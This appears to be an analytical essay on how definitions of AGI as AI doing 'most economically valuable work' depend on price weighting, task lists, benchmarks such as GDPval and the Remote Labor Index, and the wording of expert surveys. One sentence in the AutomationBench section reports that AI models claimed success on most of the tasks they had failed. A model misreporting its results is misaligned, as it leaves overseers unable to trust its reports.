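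Cheaper food explains only part of the decline. As people get richer, they spend a smaller part of their income on food, because they can eat only so much. Some of the work also moved from farms to places such as food factories and restaurants. USDA's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy* puts farms at about 0.8% of GDP in 2023, but agriculture, food and related industries together at 5.5%.

Suppose someone in 1900 had forecast when machines would do a third of the country's work. Machines have since taken over most of the labour that 41% of workers did then, so by the standards of 1900 the forecast has probably come true through farming alone. By today's standards, farm machines can't do a third of the work, because on-farm jobs were only 1.2% of American employment in 2022 (Kassel, 2023, *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment*). But that 1.2% understates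 how much farm machines matter, since without them millions of people would have to go back to the fields.

### AI does 60% of the work, or 19%

The same problem could affect an AGI forecast. Suppose that in the base year, the fixed past year that forecasters use for comparison, people do $60 billion of cognitive work and $40 billion of physical work. AI then takes over all the cognitive work. The price of that work falls by 90% and people buy twice as much of it, so it is now worth $12 billion (60 × 0.1 × 2 = 12). People still do the physical work, and spending on it rises to $50 billion.

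Base-year weights value each kind of work at base-year prices and quantities, so AI does $60 billion of the $100 billion of work, or 60%. Current-year weights use the prices and quantities of the year that forecasters are judging, so AI does $12 billion of the $62 billion, or 19%. The AI meets the charter's threshold with base-year weights but falls far short of it with current-year weights.

With current-year weights, AI's share of the work also depends on when someone measures it. On the day AI takes over the cognitive work, before prices or quantities change, its share is 60% under either set of weights. Under current-year weights, that share later falls below half, even though AI is by then doing twice as much work.

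Statisticians have a version of this problem when they measure inflation, because people buy different things as prices change. A Laspeyres price index compares what the base year's purchases cost then with what they would cost now. A Paasche price index compares what the current year's purchases cost now with what they would have cost in the base year.

Both indices need separate figures for prices and quantities, so suppose the amount of physical work in the example stays the same and its price rises by 25%, raising spending on it from $40 billion to $50 billion. The table gives the value of all work in billions of dollars, with AI's share in brackets.

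| | At base-year prices | At current-year prices |
|---|---|---|
| Base-year quantities | 100 (AI does 60%) | 56 (AI does 11%) |
| Current-year quantities | 160 (AI does 75%) | 62 (AI does 19%) |

The Laspeyres index compares the two totals in the top row and shows prices falling by 44%. The Paasche index compares the two in the bottom row and shows a 61% fall. Both figures are valid. Mixing one year's prices with the other year's quantities also gives two more answers for AI's share, 75% and 11%, and the charter doesn't rule out any of the four shares.

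Statisticians often compromise by averaging the weights of the two periods they compare, as USDA does when it measures farm productivity with a Törnqvist index. This works well for a growth rate but less well for a threshold, because whether the AI passes can depend on the choice to average. Averaging 60% and 19% gives about 40%, so the AI would fail.

### When AI's share would grow instead

AI's share fell in the example because a 90% fall in the price of cognitive work only doubled demand for it. If demand had risen twentyfold, AI would have done $120 billion of work and its share would have grown.

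Economists describe this response with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly buyers switch to whatever has become relatively cheaper. If the elasticity is 1, the quantity of cognitive work rises just enough to offset its lower price, so its share of spending stays the same. That share falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

Suppose cognitive work starts at 60% of spending and its price falls by 90% relative to the price of physical work. With an elasticity of σ, the ratio of spending on cognitive work to spending on physical work is multiplied by 0.1^(1 − σ). The ratio starts at 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. If σ is 0.3, the ratio drops to about 0.3, so cognitive work falls to 23% of total spending.

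| Elasticity of substitution | Cognitive work's share after the price falls |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 23% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 83% |
| 2 | 94% |

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, close to the value of about 0.27 that the 60-and-19 example implies. At an elasticity this low, tasks are "weak links", and the scarcest one limits how much the economy can produce. For instance, even with an unlimited supply of house plans, a house can't be built if nobody can lay the bricks.

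The history of computers partly supports this assumption. Chips now have about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and computers are everywhere. Yet Jones and Tonetti found that the share of American business income going to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. The price of computing fell faster than people found profitable uses for more of it.

Jones and Tonetti also rely on earlier estimates, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, of how easily firms swap labour for capital such as machines and buildings. These estimates come from a time when machines could replace people in only some tasks, so they are weaker evidence about an AI that could replace people in most. People might also use cheap cognitive services in place of physical ones, such as a video call instead of a business trip. If they did this often enough, the elasticity between cognitive and physical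 work could be above 1.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds the same turning point in a model of AI and labour. More AI raises labour's share of income if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is below 1, lowers it if the elasticity is above 1, and has no effect on it if the elasticity equals 1. A forecaster who uses current-year weights therefore needs a view about this elasticity as well as AI.

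### Doing more tasks, or doing them more cheaply

Even with an elasticity below 1, automation can lower or raise the share of income that goes to machines. The share falls when machines improve at tasks they already do, because those tasks get cheaper, and it rises when machines take over additional tasks.

Jones and Tonetti estimated both effects. They had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how automated each one was at different dates. In private business as a whole, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975 and 81% in 2023. Capital's share of income rose much less, from 35% in 1950 to 42% in 2023. Capital includes buildings and tractors as well as computers, so its share isn't AI's share. If "most work" means most of the tasks on this list, machines had passed that threshold by 1975, when AI did almost no paid work.

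Jones and Tonetti separated the effect of better machines from the effect of automating more tasks. They calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023. The calculation depends on an AI model's judgments about seventy years of industrial history, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. Still, it illustrates why machines can improve greatly without capital's share of income rising much.

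Capital's long-run share of income depends on whether people keep any tasks. In the simulations, if machines can never do 3% of tasks, capital's share eventually falls to zero, even though machines do the other 97%, because their output is so plentiful. If machines can do everything, capital's share rises to 100%. In an intermediate case, where the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never quite disappears, capital's share settles at about 36%. If automation continues at its historical pace, economic growth looks almost the same in all three cases for about 75 years, so it would be hard to tell early on which case the economy was in.

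Jones and Tonetti build on a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In that model, tasks that machines can't do hold back growth, but growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes another way for capital's share to rise. If machines take over new tasks quickly enough to outweigh Baumol's effect, that share approaches 100% even though the elasticity is below 1.

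AI can change the economy a great deal even if its share at current prices is small. Jones and Tonetti consider an AI that does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, with unlimited productivity. GDP rises by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3 and more than triples at 0.75, but the AI's share of spending falls to zero in both cases. Coey (2025) similarly argues that, in cost disease generally, growth slows because the fast-improving industries have made their products so abundant, and that a world with that abundance could still be very different from today's.

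### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

Prices change, and people also find new kinds of work, which a list of tasks from the base year won't include.

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that the US Census Bureau had added to its index since 1940. They compared successive editions of the index, which the bureau uses to sort people's descriptions of their jobs. The bureau added "airplane designer" in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000, and both "wind turbine technician" and "sommelier" in 2010.

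The 60% is approximate, because the bureau doesn't report how many people have each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that workers were spread evenly across the titles in each broad occupation. If an occupation employed a million people and 60 of its 100 titles were new, they would count 600,000 people as doing new work. They checked this method against detailed records from 1940 and found that occupations with more new titles had more people in new jobs, but the number rose less than proportionally. The method may therefore overstate new work in the occupations with the most new titles.

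A new title also doesn't always mean a new activity. People served wine in restaurants long before 2010, but the bureau hadn't seen enough sommeliers to give them a separate entry. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* describes later research by the same economists, which used workers' own descriptions of their jobs and found that 18% of American workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. The 18% and 60% figures cover different periods, so they don't contradict each other, but the 18% is a reason not to treat the 60% as exact.

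Technology creates new work in some occupations and not in others. Autor and colleagues matched the text of American patents to occupations. They separated inventions that could do a worker's tasks, such as an automatic mail-processing machine, from inventions that could improve or extend what the occupation produces, such as a method of strengthening fingernails. New job titles tended to appear in occupations with many inventions of the second kind. Inventions that did workers' tasks reduced employment and didn't lead to new titles.

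The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe the effect on the whole economy as a contest between automation, which takes tasks away from people, and the creation of new tasks for them to do. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds new tasks to a model of AI. In the model, labour's share of income settles at about 40% without new tasks, and at about 60% when they fully offset automation. The model assumes that people do the new tasks. A sufficiently general AI might do them too, in which case they wouldn't help labour much.

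New kinds of work make any fixed list of tasks outdated. A machine that could do every job in the Census Bureau's 1940 index, but none of the jobs added since, would do 100% of the work on the old list while a large part of today's workforce carried on as before. An old list can also understate a machine's usefulness by including tasks that the machine fails at but nobody has needed for years. O\*NET avoids some of these problems by revising its list, but the revisions make older and newer percentages hard to compare.

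Broader task descriptions stay valid for longer. Jones and Tonetti treat "till the soil" as one task, whether a farmer uses a hand tool, an ox or a satellite-guided tractor, and they tracked only tasks that existed both in 1950 and today. However, broader descriptions are also harder to test. Most people could agree on whether an AI had filled in a particular tax form, but not on whether it could "manage a business".

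### Freezing the base year

An obvious remedy is to compare AI with human performance in a fixed year. The Forecasting Research Institute uses 2025. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, takes the same approach. In its scenario of rapid progress, AI can write "2025-Pulitzer-caliber books". A capability counts only if AI can match the cost and reliability of "humans today".

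Freezing the base year solves the problem of changing prices. The AI in the example would do 60% of base-year work however cheap that work became, so it couldn't pass the threshold one year and fail it the next. Forecasts made in 2026 and 2030 would also be about the same threshold. Later updating the base year to 2035 would remove this advantage because it would change the definition.

The remedy doesn't settle how to judge jobs that have disappeared. Lift operators and typists were once common, and some of today's occupations will probably disappear too. Comparing an AI in 2045 with a claims clerk from 2025 would require records of how well clerks did their work, or people who could still do it. The Census Bureau's index couldn't be used to identify the jobs that had gone, because the bureau doesn't routinely remove old titles. An AI might also fail at claims processing only because nobody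 had trained it on software from 2025. Under the institute's definition, which covers every primarily non-physical occupation, that one failure could delay the date when AGI counts as achieved.

Changes in quality are harder to deal with. Suppose that by 2035, clients expect a legal brief to cover every relevant case in ten countries. An AI that writes briefs as well as a good lawyer did in 2025 would meet the frozen threshold but might not keep its clients.

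Estimates of how fast AI services are getting cheaper can depend heavily on how quality is treated. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured companies' list prices for using AI models between January 2025 and July 2026. Prices fell by about 7% a year when each model was tracked separately, and by about 40% a year after adjusting for the greater ability of newer models, although the plausible range for the second estimate is wide. At those rates, the 90% fall in the example would take 33 years or four and a half years, respectively. Even the 40% estimate is for a fixed amount of text, and Zhu could not establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen.

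The adjustment also needs a reliable scale of ability. Zhu built one from benchmark scores, then removed six benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into the models' training data. The models' ranking barely changed, but some estimates of how far prices had fallen became much smaller because the gaps between models had changed. A threshold such as "as good as a 2025 professional" has a similar weakness. Judges may agree that one AI is better than another but disagree about whether either is good enough.

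Setting the threshold at a particular year's human performance also leaves open which tools the human has. Many professionals were already using AI in 2025, so "human performance in 2025" could mean an accountant with a spreadsheet or one who also has a chatbot. Forecasters can fix this by specifying the tools. But by 2035, accountants will probably have much better AI, and an employer deciding whether to keep them will compare AI working alone with accountants who use it. AI could pass the 2025 threshold years before employers would choose it over those accountants.

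## What tests built from paid work show

Several research groups now test AI by giving it paid work from dozens of occupations and judging the results. The scores bear on whether an AI meets the standard in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but they vary widely between tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model matched or beat human experts in 84.9% of comparisons on a test called GDPval. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 6.3% for the same model on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of freelance projects.

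### GDPval

To build GDPval, OpenAI's researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP and looked within each for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. They had GPT-4o label every O\*NET task as digital or not, then weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its weighted tasks were digital.

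This left 44 occupations, including concierges, recreation workers and police supervisors. GDPval tests only the computer work in each occupation, so a perfect score on the police supervisor tasks wouldn't show that a model could do any of the work they do on the street.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, drawing on their own work. Each task has a request, often reference files, and a finished piece of work by a human expert. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. The full set has 1,320 tasks. Each takes an expert about seven hours on average, and at least three people reviewed each one.

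For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with the human's without being told which is which. They can sometimes guess, because models have recognisable styles and Grok's responses occasionally included its name. Two experts judging the same work agreed about 71% of the time.

In the first results, published in October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. The top score had risen to 74% by February 2026, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026). GPT-5.5 then reached 84.9%.

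These percentages count ties as successes, but the charter requires AI to "outperform" people. Brand and Burnham give separate figures for GPT-5.2, which beat the experts in 50% of comparisons and tied in 21%. Its success rate is therefore 71% with ties but only 50% without them, which falls short of the charter's "most". Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties because some human work leaves little room for improvement. That's reasonable for a task like filling in a form, where a correct answer can't be improved, but it changes the charter's requirement from beating people to matching them.

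OpenAI has since stopped giving this number at its biggest launches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) instead reports an Elo rating, a score based on head-to-head contests, from a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In the version that Brand and Burnham describe, models compete only with each other, so the ratings can't show whether any of them beats a person. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) points out that the Astra launch left out GDPval altogether, so Brockman announced the AGI era without a new comparison between AI and human experts on OpenAI's own test of valuable work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor on the firm's version, which means judges would prefer Astra's work to its predecessor's about 44% of the time.

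Even a perfect score on GDPval wouldn't meet the charter's threshold. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly 28% of the $10.8 trillion that all American employees earn. Some of that $3 trillion also pays for non-digital tasks that GDPval leaves out.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the job site Upwork who had already done the work. The projects include animating a set of earbuds, arranging "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments and drawing up floor plans. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project, and the average price was $633.

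The index covers whole projects, but not every kind of remote work. Its projects span 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve physical labour, talking to the client or working in a team. They also left out work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect on a web page, which excluded a lot of programming and favoured visual work.

Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's. The AI succeeds if most of them think its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of careful judgment than it would be if more projects had passed, because almost everything failed and evaluators who rejected every project without looking would also agree.

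The best system in October 2025, an AI agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so scoring by value instead of by number of projects cuts the result roughly in half.

By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3%. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the top score as 16.1%.) The models had improved, but some of the rise from 2.5% probably comes from better test conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the original systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, while the newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised drafts until they met its standard. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is better evidence of progress because both had the same tools, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project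 and Opus 4.8 had $50.

The result also depends on who does the judging. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier AI models. The automated judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the human evaluators' 6.3%. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed, which a judge has to open the model in the right software to see.

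### Why GPT-5.5 gets 85% on one test and 6% on the other

The type of work probably explains most of the difference. GDPval consists largely of research and writing tasks that produce documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index is largely design, video, audio and 3D modelling. Models are much better at producing reports than at detecting visual errors in their own work, such as a chair that changes shape between scenes of an animation.

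Project length is another possible explanation, since the freelance projects take about four times as long on average. On GDPval, models do best on tasks that take people less than two hours. But on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates don't fall as projects get longer, and may even rise slightly. This suggests that length alone doesn't explain the gap. It is also a problem for any forecast based on METR's time horizon, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

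GDPval's tasks are also tidier, but this probably explains less of the gap than the type of work does. Experts devised the tasks for the test, with all the necessary information in the request or easy to find. When OpenAI's researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble identifying what was required. But the freelance briefs in the Remote Labor Index are self-contained too.

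The two tests also define success differently, but the gap would widen if GDPval alone counted all usable work as successful. In the original results, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. Other experts rated about 29% of a sample of the losing work as bad or catastrophic. On those figures, at most 18% of GPT-5's work was unusable (0.61 × 0.29 ≈ 0.18), so its score would rise from 39% to at least 82%.

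GPT-5.5's results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are both valid, but they cover different work. GDPval helps show whether AI can write a market analysis, while the Remote Labor Index is more useful for judging whether it can produce an animated advertisement. People go wrong when they treat either test as a sample of all paid work.

### Office workflows and long projects

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests AI on more mundane work. Shepard and Salimans work for Zapier, which sells software that connects other companies' applications, and the tasks imitate workflows that Zapier's customers found hard to automate. In one task, a video meeting clashes with a calendar event. The AI has to find the company's policy on which meeting takes priority, rename the lower-priority one and post a summary to colleagues. A program then checks whether the right information ended up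 in the right places, and it gives no credit for partly finished work.

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score on AutomationBench, 9.9%. By September, GPT 6 Astra had scored 41.4%, according to eChai Ventures' *GPT 6 Astra is here. We ran the numbers on AutomationBench*, which reposts Zapier's results. Shepard and Salimans deliberately made the tasks harder by adding irrelevant records and misleading names, so the score doesn't measure the share of office workflows AI can do. On a separate set of simple tasks, even the small model Claude Haiku scored 97%.

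Scores reported under the same benchmark name can also differ. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark and gives Astra 69%. If "most" means more than half, Astra passes on that version and fails on Zapier's. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, has at least three scores: 18.1% from OpenAI in July, 28.8% from Zapier in September and 60% from Artificial Analysis. Comparing Astra's 69% with Sol's 18.1% would show a far larger jump than Zapier or Artificial Analysis found.

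The charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so what models can do in combination matters here too. In April, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost equal scores but solved mostly different tasks, with Gemini failing 71% of the ones Opus got right. At least one of them succeeded on about 17% of the tasks. A company could get that much work out of the pair only if it could tell which model had succeeded, and it couldn't rely on the models' own reports, because Opus reported success in 72% of its failures and Gemini in 91%.

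For *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) collected larger projects from more than 250 experts in 55 fields, all in non-physical industries. The projects had taken the experts days or weeks, and the AI has to reproduce the results using professional software. The strongest system, which used GPT-5.5, fully passed fewer than half of the tasks in the easiest tier and fewer than 10% in the hardest.

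OpenAI reports an overall score of 46.9% for GPT-5.5 on the same exam and, according to AGI Society, 59.3% for Astra. A full-pass rate of 46.9% would be hard to reconcile with the results that Sun and colleagues give for each tier, so OpenAI's figures probably include partial credit or come from a different selection of tasks. Astra's score is a clear improvement on GPT-5.5's, but it would be risky to conclude that Astra can finish 59% of professional projects.

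### Use is not ability

The Anthropic Economic Index is based on conversations with Anthropic's model Claude rather than on set tasks. Anthropic matches the conversations to the O\*NET tasks that people seem to be doing. The index measures what people use AI for, which can be more or less than what AI can do.

Usage records can overstate or understate what AI can do. A lawyer who asks Claude to tidy up one paragraph of a contract adds to the record of AI use in legal drafting, even though the lawyer wrote the rest, and a bank might forbid its staff to use a model that could do half their work. The index also covers only Claude. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey that asks workers about their use of generative AI. The survey isn't limited to Claude, but it still doesn't test how well the AI performs.

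OpenAI's researchers call measures of use "lagging indicators", so low use doesn't prove low ability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch. That is weak evidence that AI meets the charter's definition of AGI, since most people also use tools as limited as calculators.

### Average people and experts

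GDPval compares AI with very good workers rather than average ones. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of the applicants who wanted to write tasks, and required a record of recognition and promotion. An AI that loses to these experts might still beat most people in the same occupation, so it would probably score higher against average workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's requirement, the 90th percentile, is probably close to GDPval's standard, although nobody has measured the experts' percentile.

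AutomationBench and Agents' Last Exam give no human success rate. Shepard and Salimans gave models hints to show that their tasks were solvable, but didn't ask office workers to try them. An experienced administrator working through dozens of misleading records might get 95% of the tasks right, or 60%. Without a human success rate, we can't tell from Astra's 41.4% whether it outperforms humans or how far it falls short.

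### One success or three

An AI that completes a task once may fail on the next attempt, so researchers use two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on healthcare workflows, runs each task three times and treats pass^3 as the more meaningful measure, since a clinic has to handle every patient's case correctly.

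Whether a model must solve a task at least once or on every attempt can reverse the conclusion drawn from a test. Zapier's 41.4% for Astra comes from one attempt at each task. If Astra made three independent attempts and every task were equally hard for it, it would succeed at least once on 80% of tasks (1 − 0.586³) but on all three attempts on only 7% (0.414³). At the other extreme, if Astra always solved the same 41.4% of tasks and always failed the others, both figures would be 41.4%.

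| Rule for counting a task as done | Lowest possible score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in three attempts | 41.4% | 80% |
| Success on all three attempts | 7% | 41.4% |

The true figures must lie within these ranges, so Astra might pass a threshold of more than half if one success in three attempts is enough, but it can't pass if every attempt has to succeed. Trying repeatedly is a sensible way to look for a mathematical proof, because a computer can check which attempt worked, but it's a poor way to pay invoices.

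### Supervision and cost

Checking AI's work can cost far more than producing it. On GDPval, an expert's work cost an average of $361 per task, 474 times as much as GPT-5's, which cost less than a dollar. But reviewing each GPT-5 result took an expert nearly two hours and cost $86. If the expert then redid the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5's result wasn't judged better than the expert's, that would add an average of about $220 per task. The total would be about $307 per task, so using GPT-5 would save around 15%.

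Better models reduce the need to redo work, but not the cost of reviewing it. Even if every result were perfect, an $86 review would limit the saving to about 76%. This calculation understates AI's advantage a little, since companies often review people's work too. It also overstates that advantage by leaving out the cost of serious mistakes, and experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic. An AI that needs a two-hour review after every task is very useful, but many people would hesitate to call it "highly autonomous".

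The charter doesn't mention cost. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on using AI agents in companies, cites research showing that rankings by accuracy alone can favour needlessly expensive systems. On AutomationBench in April, Opus 4.7 succeeded in 9.9% of attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 9.6%. But Opus cost $1.80 per attempt and Gemini $0.54, so each success cost about $18 with Opus and less than $6 with Gemini.

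For physical work, the result can depend heavily on whether a test includes cost. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can already do three-quarters of physical job tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings. They are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of all job tasks. Only a small part of this gap arises because the first figure is a share of physical tasks and the second a share of all tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, Anthropic expects the cost-competitive share to take 40 years to reach 10%.

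### Comparing the tests with the charter

Each test measures some of what the charter requires and leaves out the rest.

| Measure | "Highly autonomous" | "Outperform humans" | "Most" | "Economically valuable work" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Partly: a day's work, but with clear instructions | Yes, if ties don't count | No: 44 mainly digital occupations | Yes: tasks valued at typical wages |
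| Remote Labor Index | Partly: whole projects, but no dealings with clients | Partly: matching the freelancer is enough | No: 23 types of freelance work | Yes: prices reported by freelancers |
| Anthropic Economic Index | No: people direct the work | No | No: only tasks people bring to Claude | Partly: use at work, but not its value |
| AutomationBench | Yes, for short workflows | No: no human score | No: six areas of office work | Partly: based on customers' workflows, but without prices |
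| Agents' Last Exam | Yes, for long computer projects | No: no human score | No: non-physical industries only | Partly: real projects, but without prices |

None of these tests measures whether AI can do "most" paid work. Combining them wouldn't solve the problem, because they overlap in some fields and all miss others, and their scores measure different things. Measuring "most" would require a sample of tasks from every kind of paid work, including physical work, and an agreed way to weight the sample.

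A low score can't settle the question either. The Remote Labor Index's 15.8% shows that AI still fails at most of one set of design and media projects. Such work is a small part of the economy, so AI could fail at all of it and still outperform people at most valuable work.

The choice of test also affects when AI appears to cross a threshold. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied more than 6,000 text-based O\*NET tasks using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. They found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. When ability rises gradually, a small change in the required level can move the date AI reaches it by months or years. On GDPval, the best models' scores, counting ties, rose from just under half to well over half between October 2025 and February 2026. On the Remote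 Labor Index, the best model still scored below one in six in mid-2026.

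## How wording changes survey and crowd forecasts

Rewording a forecasting question can move the predicted date for an AI threshold by decades, while choosing a different test can move the date when AI appears to cross it by months or years. In the clearest example, AI researchers were randomly assigned one of two very similar questions, and the two groups' forecasts were 69 years apart.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

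The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in October 2023. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers looked up everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and found 18,459 working email addresses. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. According to the survey's *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI's dangers would not be especially likely to accept.

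*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers to two questions about human-level AI. One group of 1,714 respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore the advantages of simply being human, such as being allowed on a jury, and to consider what was feasible rather than what people would adopt.

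Grace and colleagues combined the answers to each question into a single curve. The table shows the year each curve reaches 50% and the results of two earlier surveys that used almost identical questions.

| Survey | HLMI (every task) | FAOL (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Logically, HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same milestone. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, including deciding what to do next and noticing problems that nobody mentioned, so machines that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation. *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, a LessWrong post by someone who worked at AI Impacts during the last two of these surveys, explains that Katja Grace originally meant "task" to be broad enough to include a whole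 occupation. On that reading, HLMI can't arrive before FAOL.

AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap also can't be due to optimists answering one question and pessimists the other. The same conflict appears elsewhere in the survey. Respondents as a group expected HLMI in about 24 years, sooner than they expected machines to do the job of a surgeon or an AI researcher. But a machine that does every task better than people could presumably do both of those jobs.

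### Possible reasons for the gap

Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group might have allowed for a catastrophe that set research back. But the setback would have to be very long to explain the 69-year gap, and according to the LessWrong post, most respondents probably didn't read the instructions that closely.

In the 2024 preprint of the survey paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest two other misreadings. Some of the FAOL group may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". In that case, their reading of HLMI would resemble the newer definitions of AGI that leave out physical work.

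The survey gives some evidence against the physical explanation. Grace and colleagues asked the FAOL group to name an occupation that would be among the last that machines could fully take over. The most common category was computing and mathematics, the respondents' own kind of work, with 91 answers, followed by science (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts and media (39). Surgery and laboratory work do need skilled hands, but if robotics were the main reason for the late date, respondents should also have named plumbers and roofers often.

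The examples respondents saw first are a more convincing explanation. Before forecasting FAOL, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an especially difficult job. Before forecasting HLMI, they considered four tasks from a list of 39 that included folding laundry and writing a high school history essay. In aggregate, respondents gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Someone who has just thought about laundry may imagine a much easier set of "all tasks" than someone who has just thought about surgery.

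The LessWrong post proposes testing this by checking whether people who happened to get harder tasks gave later dates for HLMI. That wouldn't require a new survey, because AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses.

The existence of the gap is more certain than its exact size. To get 2116, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. This method assumes that FAOL is certain to happen eventually, which some respondents may not believe. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recalculated the curve by much the same method and found that it doesn't reach 80% until 2843. That date isn't a credible forecast, and 2116 is better read as "probably not this century".

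The gap is still large in the raw answers, without fitted curves. Among people asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50%, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among those asked about the chance within 20 years, the median was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

### Asking for years or probabilities

The survey also compared two question formats. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within fixed periods, which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years. Both sets of answers describe the same probability curve, so they should give roughly the same dates.

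In a survey by Grace and colleagues, forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead put it 34 years away. One possible reason for the gap is that that list makes 40 years seem a normal time to wait. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally. Using only one would have changed the headline date from 2047 to about 2040 or 2057.

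That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year fall in the median HLMI forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If AI Impacts had switched formats between surveys, it could have reported a large change in expert opinion when nobody had changed their mind. It avoided this by using both formats in every survey.

Framing can matter even more when people estimate small risks. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked the question.

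### How people report the survey

Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey. Seven gave a date for human-level AI: six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both dates. A reader of those six would probably conclude that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047, and wouldn't learn that a random group of the same researchers had said 2116.

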